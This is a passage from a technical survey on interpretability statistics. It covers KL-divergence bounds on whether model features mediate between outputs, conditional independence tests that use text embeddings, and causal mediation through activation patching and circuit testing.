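So if F is approximately sufficient for X, it is also an approximate mediator between X and Y. The same holds if Y is a passage of the prompt or a label that a person assigns after reading only the prompt.

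We don't need a smoothness assumption here, because the impossibility proofs rely on seeing only one value of X for each text, and we see its whole distribution. If F encodes X in its thirtieth decimal place and q doesn't use that digit, the bound still holds but is uninformative. If X and Y are strongly dependent, the bound can't be small, because X must then vary with T in a way that F doesn't explain.

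For example, suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions about each text in separate runs, and F records whether the text is legal. For each question, the probability of "yes" is 90% in half of the legal texts and 70% in the other half. It is 10% in half of the non-legal texts and 30% in the other half. The best prediction from F is 80% for legal texts and 20% for the others, which gives a bound of 0.032 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If q instead predicts 75% for legal texts and 25% for the others, the bound rises to 0.039 nats.

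If the two probabilities always rise and fall together, the actual I(X;Y|F) is only 0.002 nats. The bound is much higher because it counts everything in the prompt that affects the first answer, and a noisy second answer carries little of that information. In general, sufficiency is a much stronger condition than mediation. A feature for the subject of a text might explain why two outputs are related, but the next token also depends on grammar and on the last few words. It therefore helps to choose outputs that depend on little besides the feature, such as answers to specific questions.

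### How many prompts the bound needs

We still have to estimate the average KL divergence from a sample of prompts, and a few prompts with very large values could dominate the estimate. We can prevent this by replacing q with a mixture of 99% q and 1% the uniform distribution. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the mixture gives every token a probability of at least 0.01/50,000, so the KL divergence for any prompt is at most ln(5,000,000), or about 15.4 nats. The mixing raises the average KL divergence by at most about 0.01 nats.

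Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of bounded, independent values can fall below its expectation. If the values lie between 0 and B, then with probability at least 95%

true average ≤ sample average + B · √( ln(20) / (2n) )

For B = 15.4, the last term is 0.05 nats at about 143,000 prompts. If the values vary little, an empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance, requires far fewer prompts. With a standard deviation of half a nat, it requires about 4,500. For a yes-or-no answer, the same mixing caps the KL divergence at 5.3 nats, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 17,000 prompts.

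The number of prompts needed to check q doesn't depend on the number of features, though training a good q may take more data with a hundred features than with one. We have to fix F and q before looking at the prompts used for the bound. To compare 1,000 candidate pairs of F and q on the same prompts and keep the best, we replace ln(20) with ln(20,000), which raises the requirement from 143,000 to about 470,000 prompts.

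For an output of several tokens, we let the model generate it and add up the KL divergences across positions, with q also conditioned on the tokens generated so far. The cap grows with the length, so for 100 tokens the same 143,000 prompts give a margin of 5 nats in total, or 0.05 per token.

A natural latent must also be redundant, and we can bound the redundancy error too when F is discrete. The average loss of any classifier that predicts F from X is an upper bound on H(F|X), for human writing as well as for model outputs.

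### Replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction

Researchers already measure something similar when they evaluate sparse autoencoders. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the later layers, and compare the new next-token distribution with the original.

Suppose reconstructions computed from the features replace the entire residual stream, the vector through which each layer passes information to the next, at every position in the prompt. The later layers then get information about the prompt only through the features. Their output is a prediction q(X|F), where F contains the features at all positions. The average KL divergence from the original distribution to q is an upper bound on I(X;T|F).

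Replacing the activations only at the last position still lets later layers use the original activations at earlier positions. The prediction then depends on more than F, and the KL divergence no longer bounds what F loses. An autoencoder for the output of a single component has the same problem, since the residual stream carries other information past that component.

Many papers instead report how much the model's loss on human text increases. This equals the KL divergence on average only if the tokens come from the model itself, so a small increase in loss doesn't bound I(X;T|F). The increase can also be large. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) reported that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen,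 2025) found that briefly training autoencoders on the KL divergence reduces this increase by 20 to 50%.

However, a low KL divergence doesn't show that the features are a useful summary. A perfect reconstruction has a KL divergence of zero, because F then determines the activations and hence the output. With 64 active features at each of 1,000 positions, F contains 64,000 nonzero numbers and may well determine the whole prompt. To support the claim that a few features explain the dependence, we have to compute the bound for those features alone, which usually means training a new q.

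### Which observations the bound covers

The bound applies to one distribution of prompts. If a new distribution makes every prompt at most c times as likely as before, the average KL divergence rises by a factor of at most c. But if someone searches for unusual prompts, c may be very large, and we learn almost nothing about those prompts from the original sample.

X also has to be an output of the model. The opening and closing paragraphs of a human-written news report are both parts of T, and we don't know the distribution from which the author drew either paragraph. We could have the model write a closing paragraph, but the result would then be about the model's paragraph, not the author's.

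Finally, X and Y must come from separate runs. If a model writes two paragraphs in the same run, the second depends directly on the first. For instance, the model may invent a name in the first and repeat it in the second. Features of the original prompt can't explain this dependence, because the name wasn't in the prompt.

### Processes with known hidden states

For some artificial data, we know an exact mediator in advance. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. Let M⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry (i,j) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. The belief state b is the list of probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far. After another token x, it becomes

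b′ = b M⁽ˣ⁾ / ( b M⁽ˣ⁾ 1 )

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability that the next tokens are x₁, …, x_m is b M⁽ˣ¹⁾ … M⁽ˣᵐ⁾ 1. It depends on the past only through b, so the past and the future are independent given the belief state.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of such processes, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the map recovered this pattern from the activations. In another process, some belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The transformer distinguished these too, although the researchers had to combine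 activations from several layers to see it.

This is evidence that the activations contain a nearly sufficient statistic for the future. It doesn't show that they contain nothing else, or that a particular smaller set of features is sufficient. For processes this small, we can check whether a set of features is sufficient without sampling. With three possible tokens there are only 59,049 histories of length ten, so we can compute the average KL divergence exactly for any features we choose.

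The belief states in a real transformer may also be only approximate. Piotrowski and colleagues found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) that the first attention layer can't carry out the full update, because it combines earlier tokens' contributions in parallel instead of one after another. Later layers refine the result. A feature from an early layer may therefore closely resemble the true mediator without making past and future fully independent.

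## Conditioning on learned representations of text and images

The upper bound from next-token probabilities applies only to a model's own outputs. For other observations, statisticians have studied the closely related question of whether X and Y are independent given a whole text or image T. Tests usually assume that the distribution of X and Y changes smoothly with the conditioning variable, which Zhang and colleagues identify as a difficulty for images and text. Inserting the word "not" changes a text very little but may change every reader's response to it. Researchers therefore usually replace T with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from T, and test independence given the embedding.

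An embedding, like a set of features, is a function of T, so we can call both F. The statisticians use F only as a substitute for T, whereas the interpretability claim is about F itself. Suppose X and Y are independent given T but dependent given F. A test that conditions on F will then mislead a statistician who wants to know about T, but an interpretability researcher can correctly conclude from it that F is not a mediator. Studies of how these tests fail are therefore the closest direct evidence on whether learned representations make observations independent.

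### Embedding the observations

Replacing X or Y with an embedding can't cause false rejections, because if X is independent of Y given T, so is any function of X. But the embedding may discard the part of X that depends on Y, so the test may lose power.

*Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (Simnacher, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved this for tests that embed an image X and condition on a few ordinary variables. The embedding network can be trained on other data, or on the test sample's images without using Y. Training it to predict Y on the test sample is not safe in general, because it may memorise the Y values of individual images.

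The paper applied such tests to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In simulations with invented outcomes, the choice of embedding had little effect on false rejections but a large effect on power. With real data from about 9,000 healthy people, the tests found no link between brain structure and personality traits, given age, sex, head size and several other variables. An earlier, smaller study had a similar result. The tests may still have missed a link if the embeddings left out the relevant aspects of the brain.

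A second application is closer to a test of a mediator, because it checked whether a standard adjustment removes all of a variable's influence. Neuroscientists often subtract the linear effects of sex, head size and similar variables from brain measurements. Given the other variables, the adjusted measurements still depended on sex (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁶) and head size (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶).

### What happens when F leaves something out

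Replacing T by F is riskier, because F may omit something that affects both X and Y. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (Thams and Lundborg, 2026) gives the example of an online forum, where T is a post, X is the politeness of a reply, and Y is the number of votes the reply receives. Suppose X and Y are independent given the post, but the embedding F represents the post's topic well and its opinion poorly. If the opinion affects both politeness and votes, X and Y will be correlated among posts on the same topic.

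Suppose, for example, that half of the posts on each topic express a popular opinion. A reply to one of these posts has a 70% chance of being polite and, independently, a 70% chance of receiving a positive score. For posts with an unpopular opinion, both chances are 30%. Given only the topic, a reply is polite half the time and has a positive score half the time, but it has both properties 29% of the time, rather than the 25% expected under independence. The correlation is 0.16, so with 1,000 posts the GCM statistic would be about 5, and more posts would make rejection more certain.

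X and Y can also be dependent given T but independent given F. For example, if F is constant, conditioning on it changes nothing, while conditioning on T can make independent variables dependent. In general, independence given T and independence given F don't imply each other.

Simnacher and colleagues give conditions under which independence given T implies independence given F. It is enough for F to be sufficient for one observation, meaning that either X or Y is independent of T given F. This follows from the same chain rule as the upper bound from next-token probabilities. In the forum example, F could therefore leave out anything that affects only votes, as long as it kept everything in the post that affects politeness.

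If we first replace X with an embedding, F only needs to keep the information about that embedding. The PCM tests only conditional mean independence, so E[Y|T] = E[Y|F] is enough.

Sufficiency is itself a claim of conditional independence, with the whole text T as one of the observations, so the impossibility results apply to it too. Simnacher and colleagues consider exact sufficiency implausible for learned embeddings, even in the weaker form for means. They argue that in practice the part F misses must be small compared with 1/√n. An embedding that is good enough for 1,000 texts may therefore fail with 50,000.

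### How much correlation remains

Thams and Lundborg calculate how much correlation the missing information creates. Let

a(T) = E[X|T] − E[X|F] and b(T) = E[Y|T] − E[Y|F]

These are the parts of the best predictions from T that F misses. We can split the residual of X given F into two parts:

X − E[X|F] = (X − E[X|T]) + a(T)

The residual of Y splits in the same way. If we multiply the two residuals and average over texts, we get four terms:

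- The product of X − E[X|T] and Y − E[Y|T] averages zero if X and Y are independent given T.
- The product of X − E[X|T] and b(T) averages zero, because X − E[X|T] has mean zero among texts with the same T, and b(T) is constant among them.
- The product of a(T) and Y − E[Y|T] averages zero for the same reason.
- The product a(T) · b(T) is all that remains.

Now let R²_X be the share of the variance of X − E[X|F] that a(T) accounts for. In other words, it is the share of F's prediction error for X that we could remove by using the whole text. Define R²_Y in the same way, and let λ be the correlation between a(T) and b(T). Dividing the average product by the standard deviations of the two residuals gives

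|residual correlation given F| = |λ| · √( R²_X · R²_Y )

The square root is the geometric mean of the two R² values. In the forum example, the variance of politeness given the topic is 0.25, and the opinion accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of it, so R²_X is 0.16. R²_Y is also 0.16. The opinion moves both probabilities in the same direction by the same amount, so λ = 1, and the formula gives the correlation of 0.16 that we found.

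The residual correlation is zero if F preserves the mean of X or the mean of Y. It is also zero if F omits one aspect of the text that matters for X and an unrelated aspect that matters for Y. But a residual correlation of zero doesn't imply that F is a mediator, since X and Y could still share a hidden scale that F doesn't capture.

### Declaring a tolerance

Thams and Lundborg use the formula to build a test of independence given T that allows for an incomplete F. They start with a variant of the GCM that estimates the residual correlation itself and predicts each text's X and Y from regressions fitted to other texts. In the robust version, the researcher first declares a tolerance, an upper limit on the geometric mean of R²_X and R²_Y. If X and Y are independent given T, the residual correlation can't exceed the tolerance, whatever λ is. The test therefore rejects independence only if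 the observed correlation is significantly larger than the tolerance.

For example, a researcher might assume that the best predictions from F have a mean squared error at most 10% larger than the best predictions from the whole text. The tolerance is then 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.091. Suppose the observed residual correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02. This correlation is six standard errors from zero, so the ordinary test rejects with p < 10⁻⁸. But it is about 1.5 standard errors above the tolerance, so the robust test gives p ≈ 0.07 and doesn't reject at the 5% level.

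We can't verify from the data that a tolerance is large enough. In principle, we can show that it is too small by finding a richer embedding that predicts X and Y better than F does, but this is hard in practice. In one experiment, Thams and Lundborg combined 15,521 real forum posts with invented outcomes, so that a second embedding contained everything relevant that the first one missed. The true geometric mean was 0.109, but the median estimate was zero at every sample size. The second embedding had 768 coordinates, and the error from fitting them outweighed the information they added. Using a short summary of the richer embedding, such as its predictions of X and Y, reduces this problem.

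An overly cautious tolerance greatly reduces the test's power. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, the ordinary test detected a real dependence 90% of the time, while the robust test with a tolerance of 0.1 detected it 4% of the time. The robust test also doesn't help much with the interpretability claim, because justifying a small tolerance requires already knowing that F preserves almost everything the text implies about the mean of X or of Y, which is a large part of what we wanted to verify.

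### Summaries of parliamentary speeches

Simnacher and colleagues tested whether language models' summaries (X) of German parliamentary speeches (T) reveal the speaker's party or gender (Y) beyond what the speeches themselves reveal.

They first ran simulations on real speeches and summaries with invented values of Y. In one set, a two-valued Y depended on the speech only through 32 numbers from one embedding, so X and Y were independent given the speech. When F included those 32 numbers, the PCM rejected at most 12% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. Each rate comes from only 50 runs, so some of the excess may be chance. When F consisted of three other embeddings instead, the false rejection rate was much higher in large samples:

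| Speeches | False rejections |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

Adding a representation from a network trained to predict Y lowered the last figure to 38%. In another set of simulations, a different embedding determined Y. Leaving that embedding out of F hardly mattered when Y had two or five categories, presumably because the other embeddings contained nearly the same information. So whether general-purpose embeddings are adequate depends on Y, and a test on 1,000 texts may not reveal when they are inadequate.

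For the real parties and genders, the researchers used about 50,000 speeches and two summarising models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They tried four combinations of embeddings, and all sixteen tests rejected independence. The table shows the test statistics for two combinations that represented the speech and the summary in the same way. The 5% threshold is 1.645.

| Representation of speech and summary | Gemma, gender | Gemma, party | Qwen, gender | Qwen, party |
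|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four general embeddings | 24.7 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| The same four, plus a representation trained to predict Y | 4.2 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 18.3 |

The statistics fell sharply when the researchers added the trained representation, so the four general embeddings had lacked some information about the speaker. The remaining dependence might come from information that the larger set also lacks.

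Simnacher and colleagues conclude that the summaries contain additional information, perhaps because the models memorised the speeches and facts about the speakers during training. But they can't exclude four other explanations: F may still be insufficient, the regressions may be inaccurate, the embedding networks may also have been trained on the speeches, and speeches by the same person are not independent observations.

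An argument by Thams and Lundborg weakens the memorisation explanation. With fixed weights, the summary is independent of everything else given the speech, however the model was trained. Memorisation can create dependence only if we treat the weights as random and related to the sample. But all the speeches then share one set of random weights, and it isn't obvious that the usual thresholds apply.

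Gemma always chose the most probable next token, so its summary was a function of the speech. If the model identified a famous speech and included the speaker's party in the summary, F would lack that information, but the speech and the model together would contain it. Claims about a particular network's features treat its weights as fixed. With Gemma's weights fixed, the rejections are evidence against F as a mediator, unless inaccurate regressions or repeated speakers caused them.

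### Replies to the same comment

When the same T occurs in several observations, we can check an embedding without assuming smoothness. Thams and Lundborg did this with data from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. T is a comment, X is a model's rating of a reply's politeness, and Y is based on the reply's score. The dataset has 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments, so we can compare replies to the same comment with one another, just as we compared texts with the same value of a discrete feature.

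Conditional on the comment, politeness and score had a correlation of 0.094. When the researchers instead conditioned on representations of the comment, including two embeddings, word frequencies and facts such as the comment's own score, the estimates ranged from 0.062 to 0.072. These were all closer to the correlation with no conditioning than to 0.094, so the representations captured little of the comment's effect.

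Here X and Y are dependent given T, so the general form of the formula applies:

ρ_F = √( (1 − R²_X) · (1 − R²_Y) ) · ρ_T + λ · √( R²_X · R²_Y )

where ρ_F and ρ_T are the residual correlations given F and given T. The first term shrinks the true correlation, because the residuals given F contain more noise. The second adds the correlation that comes from the missing information, which may be positive or negative. Thams and Lundborg estimated R²_X, R²_Y and λ by comparing replies to the same comment. For one of the embeddings, the formula then predicted a correlation of 0.072, and the test measured 0.072. When they used the length of the reply instead of its politeness, the prediction was 0.093 and the measurement 0.091.

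### Comments and summaries from one model

The experiment most relevant to interpretability uses two outputs of the same language model. Thams and Lundborg gave 3,000 forum posts to the open model Qwen3-1.7B. For each post, the model wrote a comment in the style of a randomly chosen critical, enthusiastic or matter-of-fact reader, and in a separate call it wrote a newsletter summary. X and Y are the sentiment scores of the comment and the summary. Because the two calls shared only the post and the model's weights, X and Y are independent given T by construction.

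Without conditioning, the scores had a correlation of 0.516, since a negative post tends to produce both a negative comment and a negative summary. Conditioning on an embedding of the post from one sentence encoder reduced the correlation to 0.215, and using a second encoder instead reduced it to 0.232. With 3,000 posts, the standard error is about 0.02, so both remaining correlations are too large to be explained by sampling error.

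The researchers also conditioned on Qwen's own internal states. They averaged the last layer's activations over all the prompt's tokens and kept between 64 and 768 principal components. The remaining correlation was about as large as with the encoders. Conditioning on the states from a middle layer or from the last token of the prompt didn't remove the correlation either.

Because the researchers had the model, they could measure the terms of the formula by generating new outputs. They drew 20 more comments and 20 more summaries for each post, 120,000 texts in all. Let X′ be the score of a second comment on the same post. X and X′ are independent given T and have the same conditional distribution, so

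Cov(X, X′) = Var( E[X|T] )

Similarly, the covariance between comment scores and summary scores for the same posts equals the covariance between E[X|T] and E[Y|T]. Subtracting the parts that F predicts gives R²_X, R²_Y and λ.

The estimates of λ were between 0.64 and 0.72 for all the representations, so the missing information affected comments and summaries in similar ways. For the first encoder, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.218, so the geometric mean of the two R² values was between 0.30 and 0.34. The tolerance of 0.091 from the earlier example would have been far too small. With the true geometric mean as its tolerance, the robust test made no false rejections, but it detected only very strong dependence. At half that tolerance, it rejected almost as often as the ordinary test.

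Thams and Lundborg allow two explanations for the failure of Qwen's own states. The averaged states may contain less information than the individual tokens' states, which the model can attend to separately when it writes. Alternatively, the regressions may not have recovered E[X|F] from 3,000 posts. If the first explanation is right, the averaged states are not a mediator, but if the second is right, they might be.

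The redrawn outputs don't settle this. They show how much of X the whole post predicts, but the researchers still estimated how much F predicts with the same kind of linear regression. The formula also holds if we replace E[X|F] and E[Y|F] with the best linear predictions, so it can match the observed correlation closely, as it did here to within 0.006, even if F contains nonlinear information that would explain the rest. A more flexible regression on the same states could help distinguish the two explanations, especially if it removed the correlation.

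### From pooled states to interpretable features

Despite this result, the network's activations as a whole do make the outputs independent. The states at every prompt token and layer determine the probabilities of everything the model writes next, so the full set of states for the summary prompt is sufficient for the summary and is therefore a mediator between the summary and the comment. Averaging over tokens or keeping only one token's state can destroy this property. The full set isn't an interesting mediator, though, because it is close to a copy of the post.

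Thams and Lundborg did not test sparse autoencoder features, which are usually computed separately for each token. A feature for criticism of the government might fire on a single word and almost vanish in an average over 300 tokens, but taking its maximum over the post could preserve it. So a set of features may do better or worse than the pooled states, and the experiment doesn't show which.

We can reuse this design more easily than we can generalize its result. For any set of prompt features, we can generate two outputs in separate calls, regress a score for each on the features, and measure the correlation between the residuals. If the regressions are accurate, any remaining correlation is evidence that the features don't explain all the dependence.

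With many features, however, regression error alone can make a good set look inadequate. In the experiment with real posts and invented outcomes, one embedding had 384 coordinates, and the missing parts a(T) and b(T) were uncorrelated, so the true residual correlation was zero. The ordinary test still rejected 51% of the time with 500 posts and 22% with 1,000. Penalised regression can handle more coordinates than texts, but the penalty left related errors in both predictions. As a result, the test rejected 73% of the time with 1,152 coordinates that were sufficient by design, even with 10,000 posts. An autoencoder with tens of thousands of features would make such errors more likely, unless only a few of the features mattered and we could identify them using separate data.

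Residual correlation also detects dependence only in the scores we choose. For example, two outputs might share a name or an unusual phrase even if their sentiment scores are uncorrelated. The upper bound from next-token probabilities covers every aspect of the output, and a poor prediction can only raise it. The bound is therefore better for verification when we have access to the model's probabilities.

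The formula adds no information for two passages of a human-written text, such as the opening and closing paragraphs of a news report. Both passages are part of the text T, so T predicts each of them perfectly. If F determines neither passage, R²_X and R²_Y are both 1, and the formula reduces to an equality between the residual correlation and λ. No tolerance below 1 is then valid. Collecting repeats of T doesn't help, because every copy contains the same two passages. We would need different texts with the same value of F, or an assumption about how the passages vary with F.

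## Testing mediation by intervening on activations

The tests so far measure X, Y and F without changing them. Anyone who can run the network can also overwrite a feature partway through the computation and see how this affects the output. These experiments test causal mediation, the claim that a change in the input affects the output through F.

### Direct and indirect effects

The definitions come from studies of people. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, considers an educational programme that raises exam scores partly by getting students to do more homework. Suppose the programme adds two hours of homework a week, each weekly hour raises the score by 3 points, and the programme adds 4 points by other routes. The total effect is 10 points, of which 6 are indirect, through homework, and 4 are direct.

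For a network, let the input change from t₀ to t₁. Write F(t) for the feature's value on input t, and Y(t,f) for some numerical measure of the output when the input is t but we set the feature to f. Without any intervention, the output is Y(t) = Y(t,F(t)). The effects are:

- total effect: Y(t₁) − Y(t₀)
- direct effect: Y(t₁,F(t₀)) − Y(t₀)
- pure indirect effect: Y(t₀,F(t₁)) − Y(t₀)
- natural indirect effect: Y(t₁) − Y(t₁,F(t₀))

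Researchers usually average these effects over many pairs of inputs. The pure indirect effect is the effect of changing F alone. The natural indirect effect is the part of the total effect that disappears if F keeps its old value. (Pearl uses "natural" for what is called the pure indirect effect here, but recent work on networks uses it as defined here.) In the homework example, both are 6 points because the effects add up.

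### Causal and statistical mediation

Neither kind of mediation implies the other. Suppose a model answers two questions about a text in separate runs, and both answers depend only on whether the text is legal. A feature F encodes this, but the later layers use a second copy of the information instead of F. The answers are independent given F, so F is a statistical mediator. But overwriting F changes neither answer, so both indirect effects are zero.

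Now suppose the later layers do read F, and both answers also depend on the text's tone, which affects the output without passing through F. If we change only the subject of a text, the whole effect on each answer passes through F. But the answers are still dependent given F, because both reflect the tone.

The causal claim in the second example concerns one kind of change to the input, whereas statistical mediation concerns all the variation among texts. If the entire effect passed through F for every possible pair of inputs, F would determine the output probabilities. F would then be sufficient for the output, and so also a statistical mediator between outputs from separate runs.

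### Activation patching

In observational studies, something unmeasured may affect both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose motivated students do extra homework, and for each extra hour their motivation also earns them one point in other ways. A regression of scores on the programme and homework would give a direct effect of 2 points and an indirect effect of 8, instead of the true 4 and 6. Among students who do the same amount of homework, those in the programme are less motivated, because the programme accounts for two of their hours. Assigning students to the programme at random doesn't help, because they still choose how much homework to do.

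The natural indirect effect poses a further problem. It depends on how a student in the programme would have scored with the homework they would have done without it. As Pearl notes, we can't rerun history to find out. But we can rerun a network, and activation patching does so:

1. Run the network on t₀ and save the value of F.
2. Run it on t₁, overwrite F with the saved value, and let the later layers finish the computation.
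3. Subtract the result from the ordinary output on t₁.

This gives the exact natural indirect effect for one pair of inputs. Swapping t₀ and t₁ and reversing the sign gives the pure indirect effect. Unmeasured confounding is impossible because we set F ourselves and leave everything computed before or alongside it unchanged.

### Interaction effects

The two indirect effects can differ greatly. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that the difference is an interaction between F and the rest of the network:

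INT = Y(t₁) − Y(t₀,F(t₁)) − Y(t₁,F(t₀)) + Y(t₀)

Substituting the definitions gives

- natural indirect = pure indirect + INT
- total = pure indirect + direct + INT

In a transformer, some information always bypasses the component we patch, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Let G stand for everything that bypasses F, and suppose that F and G both switch from 0 to 1 when the input changes:

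| Output | Pure indirect | Direct | INT | Natural indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of F and G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 only if both are on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if either is on | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the natural indirect effect equals the total effect, although the output needs G just as much as F. In the third row, the pure indirect effect equals the total effect, although G would have been enough without F. So an indirect effect of 100% doesn't show that the whole effect goes through F.

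Vaidyanathan and colleagues also bound the interaction. Let δ_F and δ_G be the changes that F and its bypass make to the residual stream, and let Ψ be the function that later layers compute from it. INT measures how much the effect of adding δ_F changes when we also add δ_G. This is a second difference of Ψ, so we can write it as an average of second derivatives, which gives

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_F‖ · ‖δ_G‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

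The maximum is over the parallelogram whose corners are the states of the residual stream in the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if the two inputs produce similar activations, and zero if the later layers are linear between those activations.

Experiments support this. For each of several tasks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by each of the two indirect effects. When the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the model had to complete a sentence such as "After Ana and Ben had lunch, Ben gave a book to" and the other prompt contained three unrelated names.

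In GPT-2 small, the output measure was how much the model's score for the correct name exceeded its score for the wrong one. One head that copies the correct name had the largest pure indirect effect, 2.58. Its interaction was −2.28, so its natural indirect effect was only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by natural indirect effect, but only one of them did by pure indirect effect, because their output doesn't help unless later heads also have the right input.

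Making the two prompts more similar reduces the interaction but may hide part of the mechanism. For example, if the second prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, and some of the heads that detect repetition no longer rank in the top 26.

When we patch several components at once, every subset of them can have its own interaction. Earlier researchers identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small as the circuit for this task, meaning the part of the network that performs it, so there are about 67 million possible interaction terms. Patching all 26 lowered the score difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the score difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is patched. Measuring the heads outside a proposed circuit one at a time therefore can't rule out that they matter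 together.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Patching combines parts of two computations and may create a state that no real input produces. For example, suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius r centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r,0) and the second from (0,r) gives (r,r), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports divergence from the model's natural activations in several common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

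They also constructed a small network in which patching seems to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Three hidden units feed a score, and the network assigns an input to class A if the score is positive and to class B otherwise. The intervention adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to each class-B input:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
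| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B patched, first case | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B patched, second case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched inputs become class A, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the first case the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, while in the second it comes from a unit that class A uses. Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if we move the patched activations to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. In this example, though, that mixture is the midpoint between the two class-A cases, and this midpoint doesn't occur naturally either.

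A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the active third unit makes another class, C, easier to trigger, so the same patch produces class A in one context and class C in another.

Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to the activations doesn't change that layer's output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a feature, an unusual magnitude does no harm. Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still mislead someone studying an intermediate step.

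Their remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to patch. It adds a penalty for the distance between a patched activation and the average natural activation with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, training on this penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still produced the intended output more than 99% of the time. But the penalty also discourages harmless divergence, and someone has to specify the intended properties in advance.

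Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations reveals the harmful cases. They planted extra pathways in four language models that were inactive on every benchmark prompt, then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these patches in every model. These patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones.

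A better test restricts every later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. It often failed when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. Liu and Chen present that case as unsolved.

They also let an optimiser search for the best direction to patch while the planted pathways were present. When the pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of the optimiser's successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on a planted pathway. How often this happens in ordinary models is disputed. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when the optimiser had to avoid the direction the model normally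 uses. These figures come from the same test, which looks for individual neurons outside their natural range, so they omit pathways that involve only unusual combinations of neurons.

### Testing whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three formal tests of whether a circuit is responsible for a task:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
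- Independence: if we disable the circuit, the score of what remains is independent of the full model's score. A permutation test with a kernel statistic checks this.
- Minimality: removing any connection changes the score more than removing a randomly added one usually does.

Two of the six circuits tested came from transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. None of these passed the equivalence test, and only one, which continues repeated sequences in a small model, passed the independence test. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three tests, although it reproduced the model's behaviour much better than random circuits, even large ones.

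In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desired property, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject it. This is true even of the "equivalence" test, whereas equivalence tests that can verify a small difference start from the null hypothesis that the difference is large. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit, so failing a test is better evidence about a circuit than passing one.

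Later work examined whether researchers would find the same circuit again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for the connections in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. We can still estimate the mean precisely, since with 1,000 prompts the standard error would be only 1.6% of it. But finding a circuit also requires choosing which connections to keep, and most methods use fast approximations that vary more. When the researchers repeated the search on resampled prompts, two circuits shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to below 10%.

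Some of this variation reflects real differences in what the model does. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded prompts, even when the grammatical task is the same. The wordings fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common, so an average over all the prompts describes neither group's circuit well. The paper's improved scoring method makes circuits more stable when we resample prompts with the same wording, but it can't remove the difference between the two groups.

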